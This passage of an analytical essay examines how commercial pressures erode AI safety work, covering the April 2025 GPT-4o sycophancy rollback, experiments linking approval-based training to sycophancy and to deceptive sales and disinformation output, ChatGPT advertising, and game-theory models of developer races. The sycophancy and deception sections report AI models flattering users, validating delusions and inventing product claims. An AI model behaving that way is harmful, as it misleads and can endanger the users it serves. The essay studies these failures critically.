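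The gate's strength also depends on who can waive it. If the executive responsible for the launch can do so alone, the testers are only giving advice. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and in 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o despite some testers' misgivings. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups wanted a veto that no other consideration could overrule. That would protect the testers, but it would also let a faulty test block a harmless product indefinitely. It might be better to let people whose pay and promotion don't depend on the launch decide whether to waive the gate, and to make them record their reasons. A board committee could do this, though its members would still care about the company's revenue.

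Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, argues from cases at Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft that ethical review can formally remain in place while losing its influence over decisions. Reviewers get less time, or find that raising concerns with senior managers no longer changes anything. The study relies on public documents, so it can't establish what happened in internal meetings or that competition was the cause. But it does identify what an outsider would need to know about a review process, which is how often it has delayed a launch that executives wanted.

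Release gates do little for research that isn't tied to any release, which includes much of interpretability. A ring-fenced budget suits that research better, because the team doesn't have to win its chips again every quarter. For the budget to hold, the company has to say what it is a share of, when the team will receive it and who may change it. A fixed number of chip-hours each month, which the team receives without asking, would be much harder to evade than OpenAI's promised 20% was. But a guaranteed budget gives researchers less reason to spend it well, and the company still can't easily tell whether they have, so some of it will probably be wasted.

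Executives can change both gates and budgets, so both depend on executives' willingness to keep them. A chief executive can't fairly claim, as a middle manager can, to have no control over how the company promotes people. But he answers to investors, who see a revenue figure every quarter and have no comparable measure of safety.

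## How training on user approval can override safety checks

A company can count the users who liked its chatbot's answer or came back the next day, but it can't easily measure how safe the chatbot is. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, did better on those measures, though some of OpenAI's own testers had misgivings. OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become very sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of truth or their interests.

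In *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reconstructed the episode for The New York Times from interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI published its own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. The two accounts agree on most points but differ on how clear the testers' warnings were.

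### The April 2025 update

OpenAI's engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety and ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing what the users did. A version that staff came to call HH stood out. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to return to it daily.

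In early 2023, OpenAI hired a firm to track how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who had joined in 2022 to help develop products that made money and was running ChatGPT by 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the decision was "controversial at the time" because researchers did not see why usage mattered. Two years later, the rate at which users returned daily and weekly had become an important measure.

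HH still had to go through what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly. Three employees said the team opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI says, however, that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some said only that the model "felt" slightly off. Both versions could be true if the Slack discussion never reached the people who made the decision. If it did reach them, they overrode a specific warning about a fault the company already knew to look for.

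The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, when Altman announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users complained straight away. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version.

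That earlier version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had been too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. Choosing GG is in one way harder to defend than releasing HH, because by then everyone involved knew about the problem. But GG was milder and drew much less protest.

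ChatGPT kept validating some people's delusions through the spring and summer. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with it. Nine went to hospital and three died. It is impossible to tell from the cases alone how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway, but the cases are a reason to treat sycophancy as a safety problem as well as a style problem.

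### How thumbs-up data produces flattery

After a model has learned from a large body of text, OpenAI trains it on examples of ideal answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and the company decides how much each signal counts. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

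A user knows at once whether an answer was pleasant. Whether it was good advice may take months to emerge, and hardly anyone will go back to change their vote. Suppose someone asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the company's main reward signal and 0.6 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, the total scores are:

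- candid answer: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.8 − 0.2w
- flattering answer: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.6 + 0.3w

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one when w, the weight on user approval, is below 0.4. At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.69. At 0.5, they score 0.70 and 0.75. Above 0.4, training makes flattery more common even though nobody at the company asked for it.

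The numbers are invented, but a tipping point like this would help explain why OpenAI missed the problem. The update combined several changes, including the new feedback signal, better use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI said that each had looked beneficial when tested individually. In the example, suppose approval starts with a weight of 0.1 and two separate changes each add 0.2. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, but with both, the flattering one does. OpenAI's diagnosis was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

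The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this mistake because it measured whether users liked the answers, which training had already rewarded. If one candidate flattered users more than the others, that probably improved its chances of winning. To catch this kind of mistake, a check has to measure something that the training did not already reward.

The totals from an A/B test can also hide serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test with 100,000 people would include about 70 such users, and if a flattering model made them return more often, its score would rise. OpenAI had reason to doubt that frequent use meant satisfied users. In a study it ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 981 people used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most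 had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may just use chatbots more, but even then daily use would be poor evidence that the product is helping them.

### Why no test stopped the release

OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, such as someone seeking help with an attack. The company also tested for deception and false statements, but mainly used the results to track progress. Researchers were studying whether users became emotionally reliant on the model, but OpenAI had not yet turned that research into a test that new versions had to pass.

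Ignorance is an unlikely explanation for this gap. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. Because Anthropic had already found a way to measure sycophancy, the difficulty of rewarding what a company can't measure, which Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled, only partly explains the gap. OpenAI could have had a similar test if its leaders had given the work a higher priority.

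OpenAI had a warning from people whose job was to give such warnings. It describes vibe checks as a way to catch what automated tests and A/B tests might miss, so the check was working as intended when the testers disagreed with the A/B test. The leadership still followed the A/B test results, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

In the leadership's defence, the testers' complaint may have been vague, and a company that stopped for every complaint about tone would release very little. Neither account reports how often Model Behavior had objected to earlier versions or whether those objections had proved right. But OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, so it probably would not have lost many customers by testing for another fortnight. HH looked attractive because of its metrics, but the leadership still had to judge whether to wait.

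OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to consider an extra trial phase with volunteers. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems, including those based on testers' impressions, even when the A/B results looked good. That is the right remedy, as long as the people in charge of a launch can't waive it.

### Whether people prefer models that flatter them

Experiments suggest that HH did not win its A/B test by chance. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first tested 11 models from seven developers on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. They chose only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, yet the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. Because sycophancy appeared across developers, the result supports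 a structural explanation over one specific to OpenAI's staff, although the developers also borrow one another's training methods.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. In the third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a model that the researchers had set up to be sycophantic or not. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

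Across the experiments, participants also rated the quality of sycophantic replies 9–15% higher. They trusted the source of those replies more, and in the live chat they rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions. That 13% is a rise of about 0.6 points in the average answer on a seven-point scale, and does not mean that 13% more people would come back. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, told Stanford University (2026) that users know that models flatter. Yet participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair", so people who know about flattery in general may still miss it when they are the ones being flattered.

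The experiments compared approval with disapproval and had no neutral condition, so part of the preference may be a dislike of being told off. A model that disagreed tactfully might lose fewer users than these results imply. The conversations were also brief, as Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* noted, and participants only said whether they intended to return. OpenAI's A/B test partly fills that gap because it recorded whether people did return, and more of them did with HH.

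The complaints after the release are harder to reconcile with these findings. People may enjoy a single compliment but tire of constant ones. Or the complaints may have come from OpenAI's most vocal users, while many others were as pleased with HH as the test group had been. In either case, public ridicule worked as a check only because HH's flattery was so crude; GG remained the default model for months.

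### "Moloch's Bargain"

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training models on an audience's approval makes them less truthful. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches from descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. Another language model simulated an audience of 20 people with different life stories. This audience read two drafts at a time, commented on them and chose one.

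El and Zou used two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the draft that most audience members preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discards the losing draft. Their own method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the audience members thought of each draft. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, and afterwards used a stronger model to check the output for falsehoods and other harmful content.

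Their summary sets a 6.3% gain in sales beside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes beside 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in engagement beside 188.6% more disinformation. The detailed results show that the first two pairs combine figures from different training runs. The sales gain comes from Llama with rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from Llama with text feedback, while the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in disinformation from Qwen. Matching each gain with the falsehoods from the same run gives a less striking but still worrying picture. For text feedback, the results were:

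| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained model | False or misleading output, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

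Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, but most messages contained none. In one example, the trained model's message described a watch case as soft silicone, a material not in the product description. The untrained model's message did not include the case material. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience defined by traits such as age and income instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric increased again, but disinformation in the election task did not change on average. El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the trained Llama's version in 56.2% of 925 comparisons, so the training did make the pitches more persuasive to humans. These comparisons didn't measure how people react to being deceived. A customer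 who received a case made of a different material than advertised might leave an angry review, but the simulated customers never received anything.

El and Zou write about competition in markets, but the drafts that competed during training came from the same model, so the falsehoods increased without any rival company. This makes the experiment better evidence about training on approval than about rivalry between developers. It supports the view that misconduct can enter a product without anyone intending it. It does less to excuse releasing the product, because El and Zou found the falsehoods with an automated check that any developer could run.

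### GPT-5 and the "Code Orange"

OpenAI fixed much of the problem. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss a harmful pattern that developed over a long conversation.

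Some users found the new model cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had planned to shut down GPT-4o when GPT-5 arrived, but within days of the protests Altman agreed to keep it for paying customers. In October Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. According to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we’ve ever seen" and that the safer model was not connecting with users. A linked memo set goals, including raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

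These events are evidence against the view that OpenAI would do anything for engagement. It released a less flattering model and left it in place after learning that users were less attached to it. But it responded to the loss by setting a target for daily use, the kind of measure that had favoured HH in April. A faster or more capable chatbot would also attract people, so the target doesn't require flattery, but it gives a team choosing between two otherwise similar versions a reason to pick the one users find more agreeable.

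Altman announced in mid-October that the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Customers could choose its personality, and he planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. Warmth and safety may conflict less than this sequence suggests. Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from their content and found that a warm tone did not significantly change how strongly participants believed they were in the right. The harm came from replies that endorsed what people had done. OpenAI could therefore restore the friendly tone that people missed without the flattery, if it tested for flattery directly.

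OpenAI's research was supposed to be separate from its product business, but reports from inside the company suggest that this separation was under strain. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's memory could turn personal details into ads* cites an investigation by The Information which found that engagement metrics had begun to take priority in post-training, the stage at which OpenAI tunes a model's behaviour. About 630 of OpenAI's 3,000 employees had worked at Meta, and an internal task force had asked staff whether OpenAI was becoming too much like Meta. Mira Murati, who as chief technology officer had taken part in refusing compute to the superalignment team, had reportedly opposed the focus on user growth before she left. The claim about post-training is second-hand and comes from unnamed sources, but if it is right, OpenAI was again using engagement to shape its models as well as to choose between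 them.

OpenAI tried again to retire GPT-4o in early 2026 and set 13 February as its last day. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). Those users protested loudly, but this time the company did not reverse its decision. The retirement shows that OpenAI could disappoint devoted customers, though so few remained that the commercial loss was small. OpenAI had also let users set how warm and enthusiastic the newer models were, which made those models easier to accept.

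### Advertising in ChatGPT

Altman used to speak of advertising as something OpenAI could do without. In 2024 he said he liked a business model in which users paid and knew that they were not the product. In June 2025 he said that letting payments alter ChatGPT's answers would be a "trust-destroying moment". PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that he issued an internal "code red" that December, which paused work on advertising. OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans in January 2026 and began showing ads to some American users on 9 February.

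Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same day, after two years of helping to guide its safety policies and working on how it built and priced its models. She objected to advertising that drew on what people had told ChatGPT. They had confided medical fears, religious beliefs and relationship troubles, often because they thought they were talking to "something that had no ulterior agenda", as quoted in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path*. She warned that such advertising could manipulate people in ways that nobody yet has the tools to understand or prevent. She did not object to advertising in itself and accepted that models are expensive to run, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026).

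In her essay, syndicated by DT Next as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, Hitzig also rejected the usual defence of advertising, that a company must either show advertisements or reserve the best AI for people who can pay. She called this a false choice and argued that companies could keep AI widely available while limiting their own incentives to profile and manipulate users. If she is right, OpenAI had a workable alternative, and its decision to advertise may be partly a moral failure. She compared OpenAI's promises with Facebook's early promise to give users control over their data. Scripps News quoted her warning that OpenAI might already be eroding its principles to maximise engagement.

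According to a column in Advisor Perspectives (2026), OpenAI's hardest advertising promise to keep would be the one not to optimise for time spent. But keeping that promise would not have stopped HH. HH won because users preferred its answers and returned daily, and people can return every day without staying long. A promise that covered the April failure would have to limit the use of return visits and user approval in training.

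ChatGPT's advertising business has grown quickly since February. Its annualised revenue passed $100 million within six weeks and reached $1 billion by the end of August, or 2.5% of OpenAI's total, as 정 reported in *챗GPT, 200일 만에 연간 환산 광고매출 10억달러 돌파* (2026). By late October, more than 100,000 advertisers had used the platform and it covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. It still has plenty of room to grow, since Digiday's *Six thousand brands later, ChatGPT ads still have a conversion problem* reported that only 43.4% of eligible users in the United States were seeing advertisements. That figure may reflect restraint or an early stage of the rollout.

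The way advertisers pay has also changed. At launch, OpenAI charged $60 per thousand ad appearances. According to OpenAI, by August most campaigns used pricing or bidding based on clicks or on results such as purchases. Its ad revenue therefore depends less on how long people stay and more on how well it can predict what will move a particular person to act. This makes the promise about time spent easier to keep, but it also brings the business closer to what Hitzig feared. OpenAI chooses ads based on the current conversation and, depending on the country and the user's settings, on their wider use of ChatGPT.

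OpenAI says that advertising never influences ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see private conversations. AdExchanger's *In OpenAI’s Ad Business, Advertisers Come Third* reports on an industry conference talk by Benji Shomair, who runs that business and previously helped build Meta's. He said that user trust came first and advertisers third, and that OpenAI had refused some of its partners' requests. The article also describes how Anthropic used the Super Bowl to mock advertising in chatbots. Daily use of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, rose 11% afterwards, so OpenAI has a commercial reason as well as a moral one to protect users' trust.

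A newer ad format may make it harder for users to see the separation between advertising and ChatGPT's own answers. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reported in November that businesses can now build their own chatbots inside ChatGPT and promote them as "Sponsored Business Agents". OpenAI can keep its own answers free of advertisers' influence and still send users to a chatbot built to sell.

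OpenAI's evidence that this is harmless comes from its own measurements. In March, its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* reported no effect on consumer trust, and in August the company said its measures of trust and overall experience remained strong. Those results are somewhat reassuring, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the model that was misleading them. Outside researchers could check more directly by asking ChatGPT the same questions with and without advertising and comparing the answers.

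## How rivalry between developers reduces spending on safety

Rivalry may lead even managers who reward safety work fairly to cut it, because they expect another company to get ahead while they are testing. This pressure is separate from bonuses for launches and training models on user approval, which can crowd out safety work even at a company with no competitors. Economists and AI researchers have studied the effects of rivalry with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do.

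### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are developing the same powerful AI system, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each firm can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a fast firm beats a careful one 80% of the time. The risk of a disaster is 5% if both firms are careful, 20% if one is fast and 30% if both are. If a disaster happens, neither firm gets the prize and each loses a further amount, L, whichever of them caused it.

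If only one firm is fast, there is an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, and the fast firm then has an 80% chance of the prize. Its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.8 × 100 − 0.2L, or 64 − 0.2L. The same method gives the other payoffs:

| Choices | Firm's expected payoff | L = 0 | L = 150 | L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 47.5 − 0.05L | 47.5 | 40 | 37.5 |
| Firm fast, rival careful | 64 − 0.2L | 64 | 34 | 24 |
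| Firm careful, rival fast | 16 − 0.2L | 16 | −14 | −24 |
| Both fast | 35 − 0.3L | 35 | −10 | −25 |

At L = 0, each firm does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. It expects 64 instead of 47.5 if the rival is careful, and 35 instead of 16 if the rival is fast. Both firms therefore go fast and expect 35 each, although they would expect 47.5 each if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

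At L = 150, each firm does best by matching the other. Against a careful rival, a firm earns 40 if it is careful and 34 if it moves fast. Against a fast rival, it loses 14 if it is careful and 10 if it moves fast. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but settle for hares if they doubt each other. At L = 200, being careful is better whatever the rival does, though against a fast rival it reduces the firm's loss by only 1.

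With the other numbers fixed, the game is a prisoner's dilemma when L is below 110 and a stag hunt when L is between 110 and 190. Above 190, self-interest alone would make both firms careful.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the prisoner's dilemma argument, which it identifies as a central part of the case for racing. It argues that racing isn't in a competitor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race and partly because its benefits may be smaller than they look. RAND, an American research organisation, came closer to the opposite view when it modelled a race between nations, weighing the advantage of moving first against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. Its results suggest that incentives will continue to favour acceleration.

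In the two-firm example, this would largely be a disagreement about L, which covers only what the firm itself stands to lose, such as its existing business, plus whatever value its executives put on other people's losses. Suppose a disaster would cost the public 1,000. When both firms switch from careful to fast, the public's expected loss rises from 50 to 300, but this increase is an externality and doesn't appear in the table. A start-up with little to lose could be playing a prisoner's dilemma, but if its executives took the public's losses seriously, the same firm with the same competitors would be playing a different game. So the incentives used in a structural explanation may already reflect a moral choice.

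*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even an enormous L would deter nobody. In its model, all players would suffer the catastrophe, so the loss cancels out when each decides how soon to deploy. The same would happen in the two-firm example if a firm's own speed added nothing to the risk. If the risk against a fast rival were 30% whatever the firm did, speed would bring 35 − 0.3L and care 14 − 0.3L, so speed would be better by 21 at any L. Executives use similar reasoning when they say that a rival will build the dangerous system anyway. The argument depends on the assumption that one more fast developer makes no difference to the risk, which seems unlikely when there are only a few developers.

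Even when care is worth it, a firm needs some confidence that its rival will be careful too, though it needs less as the loss from a disaster (L) grows. At L = 120, being careful has the higher expected payoff only if the firm thinks there is more than about an 82% chance that its rival will be careful. That threshold falls to 40% at L = 150 and to about 9% at L = 180.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with remarks made at the World Economic Forum that January. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said he would prefer that, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". These remarks fit either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Amodei's emphasis on enforcement fits the prisoner's dilemma rather better, because in that game each player would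 break a promise of restraint even though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing.

In one model, two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good. If the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each wants to stop as long as the other does. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither goes past a certain point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice and follow. If they find out slowly enough, each may keep racing because the other does, until disaster strikes. When each firm strongly suspects that its rival will never stop, both race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either race or stop immediately, and better monitoring can make things worse by tempting each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

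*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up or slow down at will while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster can happen only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of that knowledge. Much as in the two-firm example, only racing is stable at low risk, either racing or restraint is stable at intermediate risk, and only restraint is stable at high risk. Firms in the model lose only their future profits in a disaster, so restraint can be in the interest of executives who care only about profit. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds.

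The objection to the prisoner's dilemma is therefore sound, but only partly reassuring, because a stag hunt can also end in a race. The objection does more to weaken a company's excuse that it had no choice. In a stag hunt, a company with good reason to expect its rivals to be careful has a workable option that is better than racing. It can't claim that its rivals left it without that option if it never tried to find out whether they would be careful.

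### The number of teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of how competition could lead AI developers to take fewer precautions. Each of n teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

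A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the cut brings a gain of εse/μ. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has now added ε to the risk of disaster, at a cost of ε/n. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

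s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The quantity μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. When it is small, skimping on precautions can easily decide the race.

The paper also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. At μ = 1, its formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
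|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own only | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them generally make disaster more likely. But adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. When the importance of capability (μ) is 5 and enmity (e) is 0.5, the risk of disaster is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

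In the model, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that discovers it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, gains a reason to take more risk. Fudenberg and Koh find instead that hidden capabilities make restraint harder. The findings differ because teams in the earlier model choose their precautions only once, so information can only help them decide how much risk to take. Firms that can respond to each other over time can also use information to check that a rival is holding back.

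Enmity, meaning how much a company minds losing to a rival, is the least structural of these factors. Leaders can do little about how many rivals they have or how much the technology rewards risk-taking, but they have more control over this. The distrust of Google behind OpenAI's founding may have been sincere and even correct, but in this model such distrust makes everyone less safe, because a company that dreads a rival's success will accept more risk to prevent it.

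### Racing for a prize of negative value

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that firms may race even when AGI has a negative expected value.

Suppose two firms are racing to build AGI, and the first to succeed has a 60% chance of earning 100 and a 40% chance of causing a disaster that costs each firm 200. Winning is then worth 60 − 80, or −20. The losing firm bears the same risk of disaster with no chance of earning the 100, so it expects −80. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI, but if someone is going to, each would rather be first.

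Reaching AGI has a positive expected value for the winner only if the number of competing firms is below a critical number. Above that number, firms still race to build AGI even though they would prefer that it not exist.

The same cutoff determines whether giving each firm more resources makes AGI safer. More resources always bring AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the cutoff, they also lower the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives, because firms can put more into safety as well as speed. Above the cutoff, more resources raise that risk. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that policy might combine limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain. Limiting chips across the board could increase the risk of catastrophe in a market with few developers.

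### How much of the pressure comes from the contest

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to measure two causes of haste. The first is competition for a commercial prize, since a company that arrives earlier is more likely to win it at its rivals' expense. The second is a hazard externality. If one of three labs slows down alone, it removes only its own part of the industry's danger, and its rivals share the benefit without slowing down themselves.

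The model covers a "takeoff period", from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing to spend on making models more capable. Gan then asks how far one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard, added up over the whole period, before a lab would accept it. The required reduction is

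Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly rate at which they discount later profits, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. Gan uses three labs, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. Impatience then contributes 0.25% a month, the hazard externality 0.5% and the contest 7.5%, a total of about 8.3%. A common rule that bound every lab would accept a month's delay for just 0.25%, since the labs' relative positions would stay the same.

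| Scenario | Computing spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures are scenario inputs and their consequences, not estimates of what real labs face. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs would spend half their computing power on research, then chose κ to produce that result. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain such a fast race, but provides no independent evidence that the contest is that strong.

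The share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule that is attributed to the contest also depends on which cause Gan removes first. If he removes the contest first, the risk falls by 63 of the 69 percentage points. If he removes the hazard externality first, the risk falls from 75% to 33%, leaving only 39% of the gap to the contest. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap. In a second scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, that average is 44%, so the shared hazard matters more than the contest. If the risk from racing is below about 12%, no value of κ can make the labs choose to spend half their computing on research. Surveys of AI researchers report median risks of 5–10%, although those figures don't assume a takeoff as fast as the one in the model.

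A more robust finding is that labs may offset some of the benefit of safety work by going faster. Gan's baseline fixes safety research at 5% of each lab's computing. Raising that to 25% at every lab lowers the risk from 75% to 53.6%, but the labs also increase their capability research from 50% to 75% of computing. When safety research instead becomes more productive, the faster race cancels roughly 26–34% of the gain. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, a voluntary September 2026 agreement on safety controls and audits, to have little effect on speed.

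Gan's model also suggests another remedy, which is for all labs to publish their capability findings immediately. None could then get ahead, and they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, publication is delayed and incomplete, and it would also give foreign rivals the findings.

### What one firm's restraint achieves

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues told UChicago Harris that if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Gan is more pessimistic. When one of the three labs in his model adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a drop about 27% as large as the one the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

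The two papers agree that rivals slow down in this case, but disagree more about how reliable that effect is. In Gan's model, a small act of restraint can make rivals speed up if the prize is small compared with what each lab would be worth without it. One lab's restraint improves the others' chances of winning. They then have more to lose in a catastrophe, which makes them more careful, but they may also gain more from an extra month's lead. With three labs, rivals slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would be worth without it, and Gan's scenario is exactly at that threshold. With only two labs, the rival always slows down.

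The result is also mixed in the two-firm example. A rival that learns of the other firm's restraint will go fast anyway and win more often if L = 0, but will become careful too if L = 150. Whether a company's restraint is noble but largely futile or persuades its rivals depends on which of these situations they think they are in.

Gan's 27% is less discouraging than it sounds, because only one of the three labs is restrained. Under the model's formulas, the risk would have been about 61% if its rivals had not reacted, so most of the fall from 75% comes directly from that lab's restraint and the rest from its rivals slowing down. One company acting alone could have achieved nearly its proportional share, a third, of the effect of a common rule.

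Restraint would still reduce the lab's chance of winning the prize from one in three to about 1%. But because everyone would be more likely to survive, its expected payoff would fall by only about a fifth. Gan does not report these two figures, but they follow from his formulas and starting values. On those numbers, a lab could lower everyone's risk of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points by giving up a fifth of its own expected payoff. Competition would explain why a lab refused to do this, but many people would think it should have agreed.

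A promise to slow down is also hard to keep. In Gan's model, a lab that has made one always gains by speeding up again. The more optimistic result also requires a credible commitment, and AI companies have recently weakened several of their commitments. A rival has little reason to slow down in response to a pledge that allows exceptions based on what rivals do.

### Safety research that rivals can use

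So far, each firm's precautions have protected its own projects, but a method for detecting deception in one company's model may also work on its rivals' models. Its usefulness to rivals should make the method more valuable to society, but also makes it harder to fund.

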